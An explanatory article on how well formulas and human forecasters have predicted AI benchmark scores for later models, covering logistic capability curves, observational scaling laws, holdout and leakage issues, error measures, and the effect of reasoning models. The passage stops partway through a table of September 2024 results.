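# Testing Predictions of AI Benchmark Scores on Models Released Later

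## What is being predicted, and what counts as a test on later models?

AI developers and outside evaluators measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs to fix. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and models with more training tend to score higher. Researchers have used these patterns to build formulas that predict scores nobody has measured yet.

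Researchers predict benchmark scores partly to save money. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that a new model now comes with scores on 40 or more benchmarks, and that further evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead try to estimate when AI agents will reach critical levels of capability, so that society has time to prepare. Both groups are interested in later releases, meaning models made public after the researchers collected the data for their fit. A formula can fit every existing model closely and still predict later ones poorly.

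### Compute, capability and the S-shaped curve

The traditional predictor of a score is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Unless stated otherwise, such figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

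Llama-2-7B belongs to a family of models that Meta built with the same recipe, including 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Performance rises quite regularly with compute within a family like this one, but not across families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, attribute the difference to some developers using compute more efficiently, through better data or methods. A formula based only on compute will therefore make the same prediction for two models trained with equal compute, even if one was trained much more efficiently.

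Capability scores are one way around this problem. A capability score is one number, or a few, that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues obtain theirs from principal components, weighted averages that capture most of the variation between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit a single number per model, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

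score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a the slope, which depends on how widely the tasks on the benchmark vary in difficulty. This is the logistic curve. It is S-shaped: flat near 0% while the benchmark is far too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%. Where capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

The same gain in capability raises a benchmark score more in the middle of the curve than near the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by one unit scores 73%, by two units 88%, and by three units 95%. The step from zero to one adds 23 points, while the step from two to three adds only 7. (On the scale of Ho and colleagues, one unit is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.) A forecaster who misjudges capability by a full unit will therefore look badly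 wrong on a benchmark where models score near 50%, but nearly right on one they have almost mastered.

Scores on real benchmarks seldom range from 0 to 100. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below full marks. The curve then runs between this floor and ceiling, with its midpoint halfway between them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that scores also vary by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs of the same test, and that different testing software sometimes changes them by more than 5 points. This noise limits how accurately any method can predict scores.

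A single number also misses some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's Gemini models beat their predictions on GeoBench. They read this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. Their single number still reproduces most scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

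An observational scaling law predicts a target score from a few capability scores, using a relation fitted across public models from many families. Ruan and colleagues assume that each family converts compute into capability at its own rate, and that the same logistic curve relates capability to the target score in every family. The second step does not use compute, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers keep the amount of compute secret.

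### Two kinds of prediction

Suppose a company releases a model and publishes five of its scores. Using those five to estimate a sixth is a conditional prediction. Estimating the sixth a year earlier, from only an expected release date or an expected amount of training compute, is a forecast over time. Statisticians have long distinguished the two. The textbook section *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, calls a forecast "ex-post" if it may use the later values of the predictors and "ex-ante" if it may not.

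Pimpale and colleagues also point out that observational scaling laws can predict a new model family's scores only after someone has run several benchmarks on it. They want to forecast scores for models that do not exist yet, so they start from release date or compute. Their "one-step" methods predict the benchmark score directly from date or compute with a logistic curve. Their "two-step" methods first predict a capability score from date or compute with a straight line, then predict the benchmark score from the capability score with a logistic curve.

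Success at conditional prediction is weak evidence of success at forecasting over time. Suppose a logistic curve with a slope of 1 exactly relates capability to score on some benchmark. A forecaster expects next year's best model to have a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and so predicts a score of 50%. The model turns out to be one unit more capable and scores 73%. The forecast is 23 points too low because the forecaster underestimated how fast the field would move. Someone who first measured the model's capability on other benchmarks would have correctly predicted 73%, without having to estimate the rate of progress.

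Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models, from those released just after DeepSeek-R1 (an open reasoning model from January 2025) through GPT-5.1, and predicted each one's scores from older models plus a few of its own scores. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. Some of this decline occurs because the pooled measure counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The rest comes from real information about the new model, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a small set of its own scores contributes more than additional older models do. Known scores can therefore help someone skip a few tests on a new model, but they don't help predict what the next model will be able to do, because it has no known scores yet.

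### From loose tests to strict ones

Any claim of accuracy depends on a holdout test, in which the researcher fits the relation to some models and checks it on others. The strength of this evidence depends on which models the researcher leaves out of the fit.

The loosest test is a random holdout, in which the researcher sets aside a random subset of the models. Nearly every test model then has close relatives in the fit, with similar scores and often from the same developer, so the task is mostly interpolation. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this overstates a method's accuracy. They studied a narrower kind of conditional prediction, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, and compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. When they chose the test models at random, a simple regression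 cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When they fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest, most methods no longer beat the plain average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result. With the top 30% of models as the test set, a plain random sample of questions did better than every structured method except one, which uses the new model's sampled answers to correct its own bias.

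Holding out stronger models is therefore an improvement. Ruan and colleagues did this for their main results. They fitted their laws to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested the laws on the 30 models trained with more. Where the compute figures were secret, they held out the top 10% of performers instead.

But the stronger models in the test set were not all released later than the models used for the fit. Llama-2-70B, from July 2023, is above the compute line and so is in the test set, while Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from December 2023, is below it and is used for the fit. The fit can therefore reflect training methods newer than some of the models it is used to predict, which a real forecaster would not have known about.

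A holdout by release date removes that advantage because the researcher fits the relation only to older models and tests it on newer ones. The test is a backtest if the newer scores are already available when the researcher runs it. For their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. A test like this may still be easier than a holdout of stronger models if the newer group consists largely of small models well inside the range of the older ones, or appeared only weeks after the cutoff. Some of the windows in this backtest were as short as two months.

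The strictest test is a preregistered forecast, where researchers publish the prediction, or the complete formula, before the models used to test it are released. Ruan and colleagues did this in May 2024 for their own scaling laws. Preregistration prevents researchers from adjusting the formula to fit the results, but someone must still decide which new models count and what settings to test them under.

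### Information from the future

A backtest differs from a preregistered forecast mainly in its greater risk of leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) define leakage as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or prepare the data. They gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, some of which reached wildly overoptimistic conclusions as a result. One type is temporal leakage, in which a model meant to predict the future is trained on data from after the test cases. The checklist *REFORMS* (2023) warns that randomly splitting a time series can cause this type of leakage.

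Splitting models by release date keeps later models out of the data used for extrapolation, but the predictors themselves may still rest on estimates from later observations. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for catching leakage in biomedical research, points to this problem, and it can affect capability scores. Suppose a very hard benchmark appears in early 2024 and every model scores close to zero. Those scores provide almost no information about the benchmark's difficulty or slope, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their own fit overstates the difficulty of such benchmarks. When better models score higher in 2025, a new fit revises the benchmark's difficulty, and with it the capability scores of the 2024 models that took the test. A researcher who cuts the revised series at the end of 2024 and extrapolates from there is using information from 2025, even though the extrapolation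 includes no 2025 models.

Elo ratings raise a similar problem because the pool of rated models changes with every release. The website Chatbot Arena computes these ratings from users' votes between pairs of answers, and Pimpale and colleagues caution that a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool used to calculate it.

The remedy is to repeat every step of the calculation using only the data available at the cutoff. Ruan and colleagues filled in missing scores and computed principal components using only the models used for fitting. Pimpale and colleagues also recomputed their components for each cutoff and left out the benchmark they were predicting.

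It is harder to check whether future data influenced the choice of method. A researcher may try several curves and capability scores, see which combination does best on the newer models, and present that one. The selection then uses future data even if no single calculation does. Kapoor and Narayanan list a similar mistake, choosing predictors using the test data. In the test on 27 later models described above, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all models released after each target, but they had already chosen their default method by comparing variants on the complete set of scores from May 2026. The leading variants performed almost equally well, so the effect of this choice is probably small. The choice of cutoff date can also affect the results, and not always in the method's favour. Ho and colleagues deliberately placed one cutoff in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and called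 it in some sense the most pessimistic date they could have picked.

Leakage can also run through family ties. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) works with large numbers of models that developers adapted from shared base models, and a random split of such a collection would put near-copies on both sides. (Its target is a capability boundary, the score that only a small, fixed share of models with a given training compute exceed, so the natural check is to count how many later models cross the line.)

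### The size and the direction of errors

Most studies summarize their errors in one number, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight and removes the sign of every error. On benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.08 corresponds to 8 percentage points.

Signed error is the actual score minus the predicted score, so a positive value means that the prediction was too low. The sign is often the interesting part, and it is lost when only the size of the error is reported. For example, if a formula predicts scores of 40, 50 and 60 for three new models and they actually score 45, 55 and 65, the signed error is +5 for each model.

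| Actual scores | Signed errors | RMSE | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 58, 66 | +10, +8, +6 | 8.2 | +8.0 |
| 50, 42, 66 | +10, −8, +6 | 8.2 | +2.7 |

The two outcomes are equally bad by RMSE but call for different responses. In the upper row, every model scored above its prediction by a similar amount, so raising all predictions by 8 points would remove nearly all the error. In the lower row, some models scored above their predictions and others below, so no uniform correction would help much. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. The mean signed error accounts for 96% of the squared error in the upper row and about 11% in the lower row. If a whole generation of models outperforms its forecasts, the errors should look like those in the upper row.

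### Reasoning models as a test case

Such a generation became a real possibility on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It was an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning it generates its own attempts at a problem. An automatic check or another model grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more frequent. The finished model can use more or less computation on each answer by writing a longer or shorter chain.

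According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at answer time, and the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those of pretraining. This is a problem for older fits that use pretraining compute as their input, because a developer can raise scores by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it already has, without any more pretraining. A model's score also becomes less fixed. Elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and extra computation to get the best performance from a model, had always affected scores, and it raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME by 19 points. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

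The gains were uneven, too. These are OpenAI's single-attempt figures for o1-preview and for GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 25.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 22.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 4.3 |

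The logistic curve predicts some of this unevenness, because MMLU was already close to its ceiling. Converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) adjusts for this by turning the S-curve into a straight line. AIME then gains 2.1 units and MMLU 0.5, so the ratio between the two gains falls from about eight to about four. AIME may have a steeper slope, or reinforcement learning may have raised mathematical ability more than broad knowledge, but two models are not enough to tell what explains the remaining difference.

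Relations fitted before September 2024 were based almost entirely on models whose progress came from pretraining. Ruan and colleagues closed their collection of later models on 1 September, eleven days before o1-preview appeared. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all their fits rested on models from the pretraining era, and that reasoning models might invalidate the forecasts by bringing faster progress. The expected failure for a forecast over time is therefore a run of scores above the forecast. A conditional prediction could miss in either direction. If reinforcement learning did favour mathematics, predicting o1-preview's AIME score from its MMLU score alone would tend to give too low a result, while predicting its MMLU score from its AIME score alone would tend to give too high a result.

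## How did extrapolations made before 2024 fare?

Forecasters began extrapolating the scores of language models soon after OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. Some fitted curves to the scores of existing models, while others relied on the judgement of paid forecasters. Most of the later models used to test these predictions came out before o1-preview.

### Curves drawn through GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) starts from eight models of different sizes that OpenAI trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had tested all eight on 11 groups of tasks, including translation, reading comprehension, question answering and arithmetic.

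Finnveden used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, as a capability score. The first step was to relate benchmark scores to loss. The second was to estimate, using a formula from OpenAI, how large a model and how much text a developer would need to reach a lower loss.

To compare different tasks, Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best performance that seemed possible:

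rescaled score = (score − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

On a test with four options and a plausible maximum of 95%, a raw score of 60% is rescaled to (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5. Finnveden then drew a straight line and an S-curve through most groups, expecting the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%. The S-curves seemed more likely to be too low, because the points showed no sign of bending yet. Three groups fitted a straight line badly. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose quickly. On ANLI, whose questions people had written so that earlier models would get them wrong, scores began to rise only with the full-sized GPT-3.

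The first check came in spring 2022, when Google released the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much compute as GPT-3. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden plotted the new model against the old S-curves without refitting them. A second check, in May 2023, compared GPT-4 with curves fitted to both GPT-3 and PaLM. Both checks compared points with curves on a chart, and neither reported the errors in percentage points.

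| Model | Above the curves | On the curves | Below the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (a mixed set of language tests) | Common-sense reasoning, reading | Completing passages, Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), question answering |
| GPT-4 | ARC (grade-school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (harder pronoun problems), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

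PaLM also improved greatly on ANLI, but an S-curve could plausibly account for the gain. Averaged over all groups, PaLM was almost exactly on the trend, and so was GPT-4 on its four benchmarks. Finnveden put little weight on the PaLM average because it counted every group equally, regardless of the quality of the tests. Developers had also had two years since GPT-3 to improve their methods. Those improvements should have put a model above curves based on size and data alone, so a result on the curves was, if anything, slightly disappointing.

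Another reason GPT-4 was a weak test is that models had already nearly mastered the four benchmarks, so scores were on the flat top of the S-curve. GPT-4's place on the horizontal axis also depended on an outside estimate of its training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finnveden checked PaLM 2 at the same time, using a leaked figure for its size, and found much the same pattern as for PaLM.

The step from compute to loss did worse than the step from loss to scores. In March 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Finnveden therefore switched to DeepMind's formula for the 2023 check:

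reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and reducible loss is the part of the loss that a larger model or more text could remove. For PaLM, the first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.19, so extra text would have helped it far more than extra parameters. A developer who follows this formula reaches a given loss with less compute. Switching to the formula therefore made predicted progress faster, even without data from new models. The 2020 forecast had overestimated the compute needed for a given score, even where its curves from loss to score were accurate.

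### Why averages were easier to predict than single tasks

In January 2024, David Owen published a broader test, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, covering 11 model architectures and five orders of magnitude of training compute. Owen used models with less compute to predict the scores of models with about ten times more. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, predictions of the overall score were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection were off by an average of 18 points, though still clearly better than chance.

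Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If each of 23 tasks had an independent error of about 18 points, the error of their average would be about 18 / √23, or 4 points. Owen's figure of 6 suggests that the errors were not fully independent because models tended to beat or miss their predictions on several tasks at once, though the comparison is rough because the two error figures cover different sets of tasks. Single tasks also tend to improve more abruptly, as arithmetic did among the GPT-3 models. A curve fitted to the flat part gives almost no information about when the rise will begin. In an average over many tasks, these rises are spread out.

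Owen held out models by compute rather than release date, so the test has the same weakness as the main tests by Ruan and colleagues. Owen also reports absolute errors, which don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

### The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU

Human forecasters faced a harder target. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Any result published in time counted, so a new prompt or training method could decide the outcome, whereas Finnveden's curves only had to predict how larger models would score when tested in the same way as GPT-3. One of the four benchmarks was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best system scored 6.9% when the forecasts were commissioned.

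The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a prediction platform that pays people for accuracy. Their first results came in a year later:

| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

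The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should miss about one result in ten, but these missed two out of four. The forecasters overestimated the score on just one benchmark, the only one that measures resistance to attack.

The MATH error depended heavily on timing. The winning score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text and published on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high. But timing does not explain the whole error. The forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva came within two points of their 2025 figure three years early.

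Low pay and awkward software may explain some of the Hypermind forecasters' overconfidence, but they don't explain why people working separately all expected slow progress. Hypermind's prize money came to about $80 per participant for each benchmark, spread over four years of questions, and its software limited how wide some of the forecasters' distributions could be. Neither problem affected a second forecast, which Steinhardt commissioned for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Samotsvety predicted the best MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast. The forecaster Eli Lifland had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the crowd expected as much progress as it did.

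### Later rounds

Steinhardt also made forecasts for the next round, described in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). His research group spent an hour listing possible sources of progress and estimating how many points each might add. On MATH, they estimated that improvements such as better ways of choosing among several answers would add about 21 points over the year. The group also extrapolated from past scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and at that pace would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Steinhardt then raised the final median forecast to 73%, partly to bring it closer to the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

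In June 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The record on MMLU was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself.

| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH | Signed error | MMLU | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median | 73 | −3.4 | 82 | +4.4 |
| Hypermind median | 64.1 | +5.5 | 72.5 | +13.9 |
| Trend continued without slowing | 85.1 | −15.5 | 89 | −2.6 |

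Steinhardt's errors were small and had opposite signs. Continuing the trend gave scores that were too high on both benchmarks, and much too high on MATH. The Hypermind crowd's forecast for MMLU was again well below the result, even though a likely source of improvement was already visible. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla, the record holder, on the scientific subjects in MMLU. Taking the better of the two models in each area would already have given 74.2%, more than the crowd expected for the following year.

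These results cover only two benchmarks, and they depend on the rules for what counted. The work that set the MATH record also described a better way of choosing among many attempts, which would have added about 10 points, but this method did not qualify because its training had used data that the rules excluded. If it had qualified, Steinhardt's MATH forecast would have been about 7 points too low instead of 3 points too high.

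In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) predicted 2024 scores on both benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that superforecasters had given the eventual MATH outcome a probability of 9.3% and the MMLU outcome 7.2%, while the experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. Part of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, around the time Google published Minerva, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%.

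According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in the tournament did no better across its 38 resolved questions than a rule that extended the current trend, or than one that assumed no change. Most of the questions were not about AI benchmarks, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which suits such rules. For the MATH benchmark in 2021, the no-change rule would have predicted that the score would stay at 6.9%.

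Forecasts of the best MATH score in 2025 were too low. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast was that the best score would reach 88% by June 2025. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021), closed on 1 January 2025 with a result of 94.8%, the score OpenAI had reported for its reasoning model o1. Since a record can only rise, the 2022 forecast was at least 6.8 points too low, and Hypermind's 2021 forecast of 52% was at least 42.8 points too low. Most of Hypermind's error predated o1, because the record had passed 52% by June 2023.

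### What was already known about mathematics

People who followed these forecasts therefore knew, more than two years before reasoning models existed, that forecasters had greatly underestimated progress on mathematics. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt (2022) told researchers that progress had been much faster than the commissioned forecasts predicted. Forecasters in early 2024 thus had reason to doubt that scores on new mathematics benchmarks would follow a smooth curve.

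The reasons for the 2022 miss were also known, and they had more to do with methods and training data than with a larger pretraining run. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva's results supported this. As Steinhardt notes, its largest version had almost nine times as many parameters as the next largest but scored only 7 points higher. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step and was trained on much more mathematics than earlier models.

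Minerva gained 17 points from elicitation, by answering each problem repeatedly. With a single attempt per problem, it would have scored about 33%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too low by roughly 21 points instead of 38. A curve based on pretraining compute cannot account for the gain from repeated answers. Later reasoning models relied much more heavily on both written-out reasoning and extra computation at answer time.

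The early errors did not give forecasters a reliable correction for the next generation of models. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for MATH was already slightly too high, and adding the 2022 error to it would have given 111%. In Finnveden's checks, average scores stayed close to their curves over roughly eightfold increases in compute, but those checks included no competition mathematics. Before September 2024, forecasters had good reason to expect modest errors on averages of familiar tasks and occasional very large errors on mathematics, but they had little evidence about when the next large error would come.

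## Did the preregistered scaling laws of May 2024 predict the models released that summer?

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published eleven formulas for predicting benchmark scores and promised to check them, without refitting, on models released later. That September they reported results for seven. The predictions were mostly good, with typical errors of about 5 to 11 percentage points, roughly half or less of the errors from formulas based on training compute alone. However, each prediction used the new model's own scores on other benchmarks, so the test did not address how fast scores would rise.

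### From eight scores to a prediction

Ruan and colleagues began by collecting the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A base model has been pretrained but has not had the extra training that turns it into a chatbot. Four of the benchmarks test knowledge and common sense (MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande). The others are GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and XWinograd (pronoun problems in several languages).

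Because these scores tend to rise and fall together, principal component analysis can replace them with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and each further component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. These are the weights for the full set of models:

| Benchmark | First component | Second component | Third component |
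|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC-C | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The first component resembles an overall average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second is high for models that are better at mathematics and programming than expected from their common-sense scores, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97% of the variation, and Ruan and colleagues used all three as capability scores.

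The next step is a logistic regression, which relates the three components to the score on the target benchmark:

score = (1 − h) + h / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = a + b₁·PC1 + b₂·PC2 + b₃·PC3

The regression estimates the constant a, the three b coefficients and h. The lower bound on the predicted score is 1 − h, which Ruan and colleagues restricted to between 0 and 0.2. It was zero in most fits.

Finally, they expressed P in units of compute. Within the Llama-2 family, P rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They fitted a line to those models and used it to calculate how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match any other model's P, which they call Llama-2-equivalent compute. This step only relabels the chart's horizontal axis and doesn't change the predicted score.

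Two models show why the relabelling is useful. Meta trained Llama-2-13B with 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, and Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-7B with almost as much, 1.68 × 10²³. But the Qwen model scores 62% on MMLU and 35% on HumanEval, while the Llama model scores 54% and 18%. On GSM8K with written-out reasoning, a formula based on compute predicts 26% for the Llama model and 27% for the Qwen model. The formula based on components predicts 27% and 51%. The Qwen model's Llama-2-equivalent compute on this task is about three times its real compute.

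A model's equivalent compute also depends on the task, because each target benchmark has its own coefficients. For Qwen1.5-7B, it is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP on GSM8K when the model must answer directly, and about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP on three-digit subtraction. Equivalent compute therefore helps in reading one chart at a time but is a poor general measure of a model's capability.

### One formula worked through

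The simplest of the preregistered formulas predicts how well a model unscrambles words:

logit(score) = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

Here C is the Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the same conversion that straightened the S-curve earlier. For Llama-2-70B, C is 840 and log₁₀ C is 2.92, so the right-hand side is −0.26, which converts to a score of about 0.44.

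| Llama-2-equivalent compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Logit | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 84 (Llama-2-7B) | −2.26 | 0.09 |
| 840 (Llama-2-70B) | −0.26 | 0.44 |
| 8,400 | 1.74 | 0.85 |

Each tenfold increase in C adds 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. The first tenfold increase here adds 34 points and the second 42.

This formula was fitted only to models up to Llama-2-7B, most of which could hardly do the task. The steep middle of the curve and everything above it are extrapolated.

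Nobody knows C for a new model, but the formula can be used without it because the published table also gives each formula in terms of benchmark scores. For word unscrambling, the largest coefficients are 5.73 for HellaSwag and 3.02 for ARC-C, while HumanEval has almost no influence at −0.08. A user multiplies each of the eight scores, written as fractions, by its coefficient, adds the products, subtracts 12.28 and converts the result from a logit back to a fraction.

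### The record before the new models arrived

The original evidence came from the holdout by compute, in which Ruan and colleagues fit the scaling laws to 47 models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They concentrated on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. The tasks were word unscrambling, questions in Persian, and two kinds of arithmetic.

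The researchers made the test harder for the arithmetic tasks by lowering the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removing GSM8K from the inputs. Too many models below the usual cutoff could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, which would have made prediction trivial.

The scaling laws also include a separate formula for GSM8K scores under each of three ways of prompting. In the plain version, the model gives its answer directly. With chain-of-thought, the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning first. With self-consistency, the model writes five chains of reasoning and the most common answer counts. For Llama-2-70B, the plain formula predicts 17% and the chain-of-thought formula predicts 61%, a difference of 44 points from the prompt alone.

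On these seven tasks, the error on the 30 or so stronger models ranged from about 3 to 13 points. But the root-mean-square error was 31 points on another BIG-Bench task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, which Ruan and colleagues didn't include in the preregistration. They suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover that skill.

These results had a weakness that no holdout by compute could remove. Ruan and colleagues kept three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, which means they chose the number with the test models' scores in view. The choice mattered a great deal for some tasks:

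| Components used | Error, three-digit subtraction | Error, GSM8K with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 14 |
| 2 | 60 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 22 | 17 |

(Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points, on the stronger models.) Three could have worked best for these particular models by chance. Publishing the formulas in May fixed that choice, the curve and all the coefficients before the summer's results came in.

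### The results of September 2024

To test their predictions, Ruan and colleagues collected 20 more models from eight families by 1 September. The hardest test was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with more than 400 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the scaling laws. Others came from the Qwen2 family, which includes Qwen2-72B, and from Google's Gemma 2.

The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors printed on the charts. The "before" columns cover the original test models, and the "after" columns come from the updated charts, which include the new models.

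| Task | Components, before | Components, after | Compute, before | Compute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 5.1 | 6.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Persian questions | 3.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13.0 | 11.4 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11.0 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 6.9 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
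| GSM8K, five chains | 7.5 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 21.4 |

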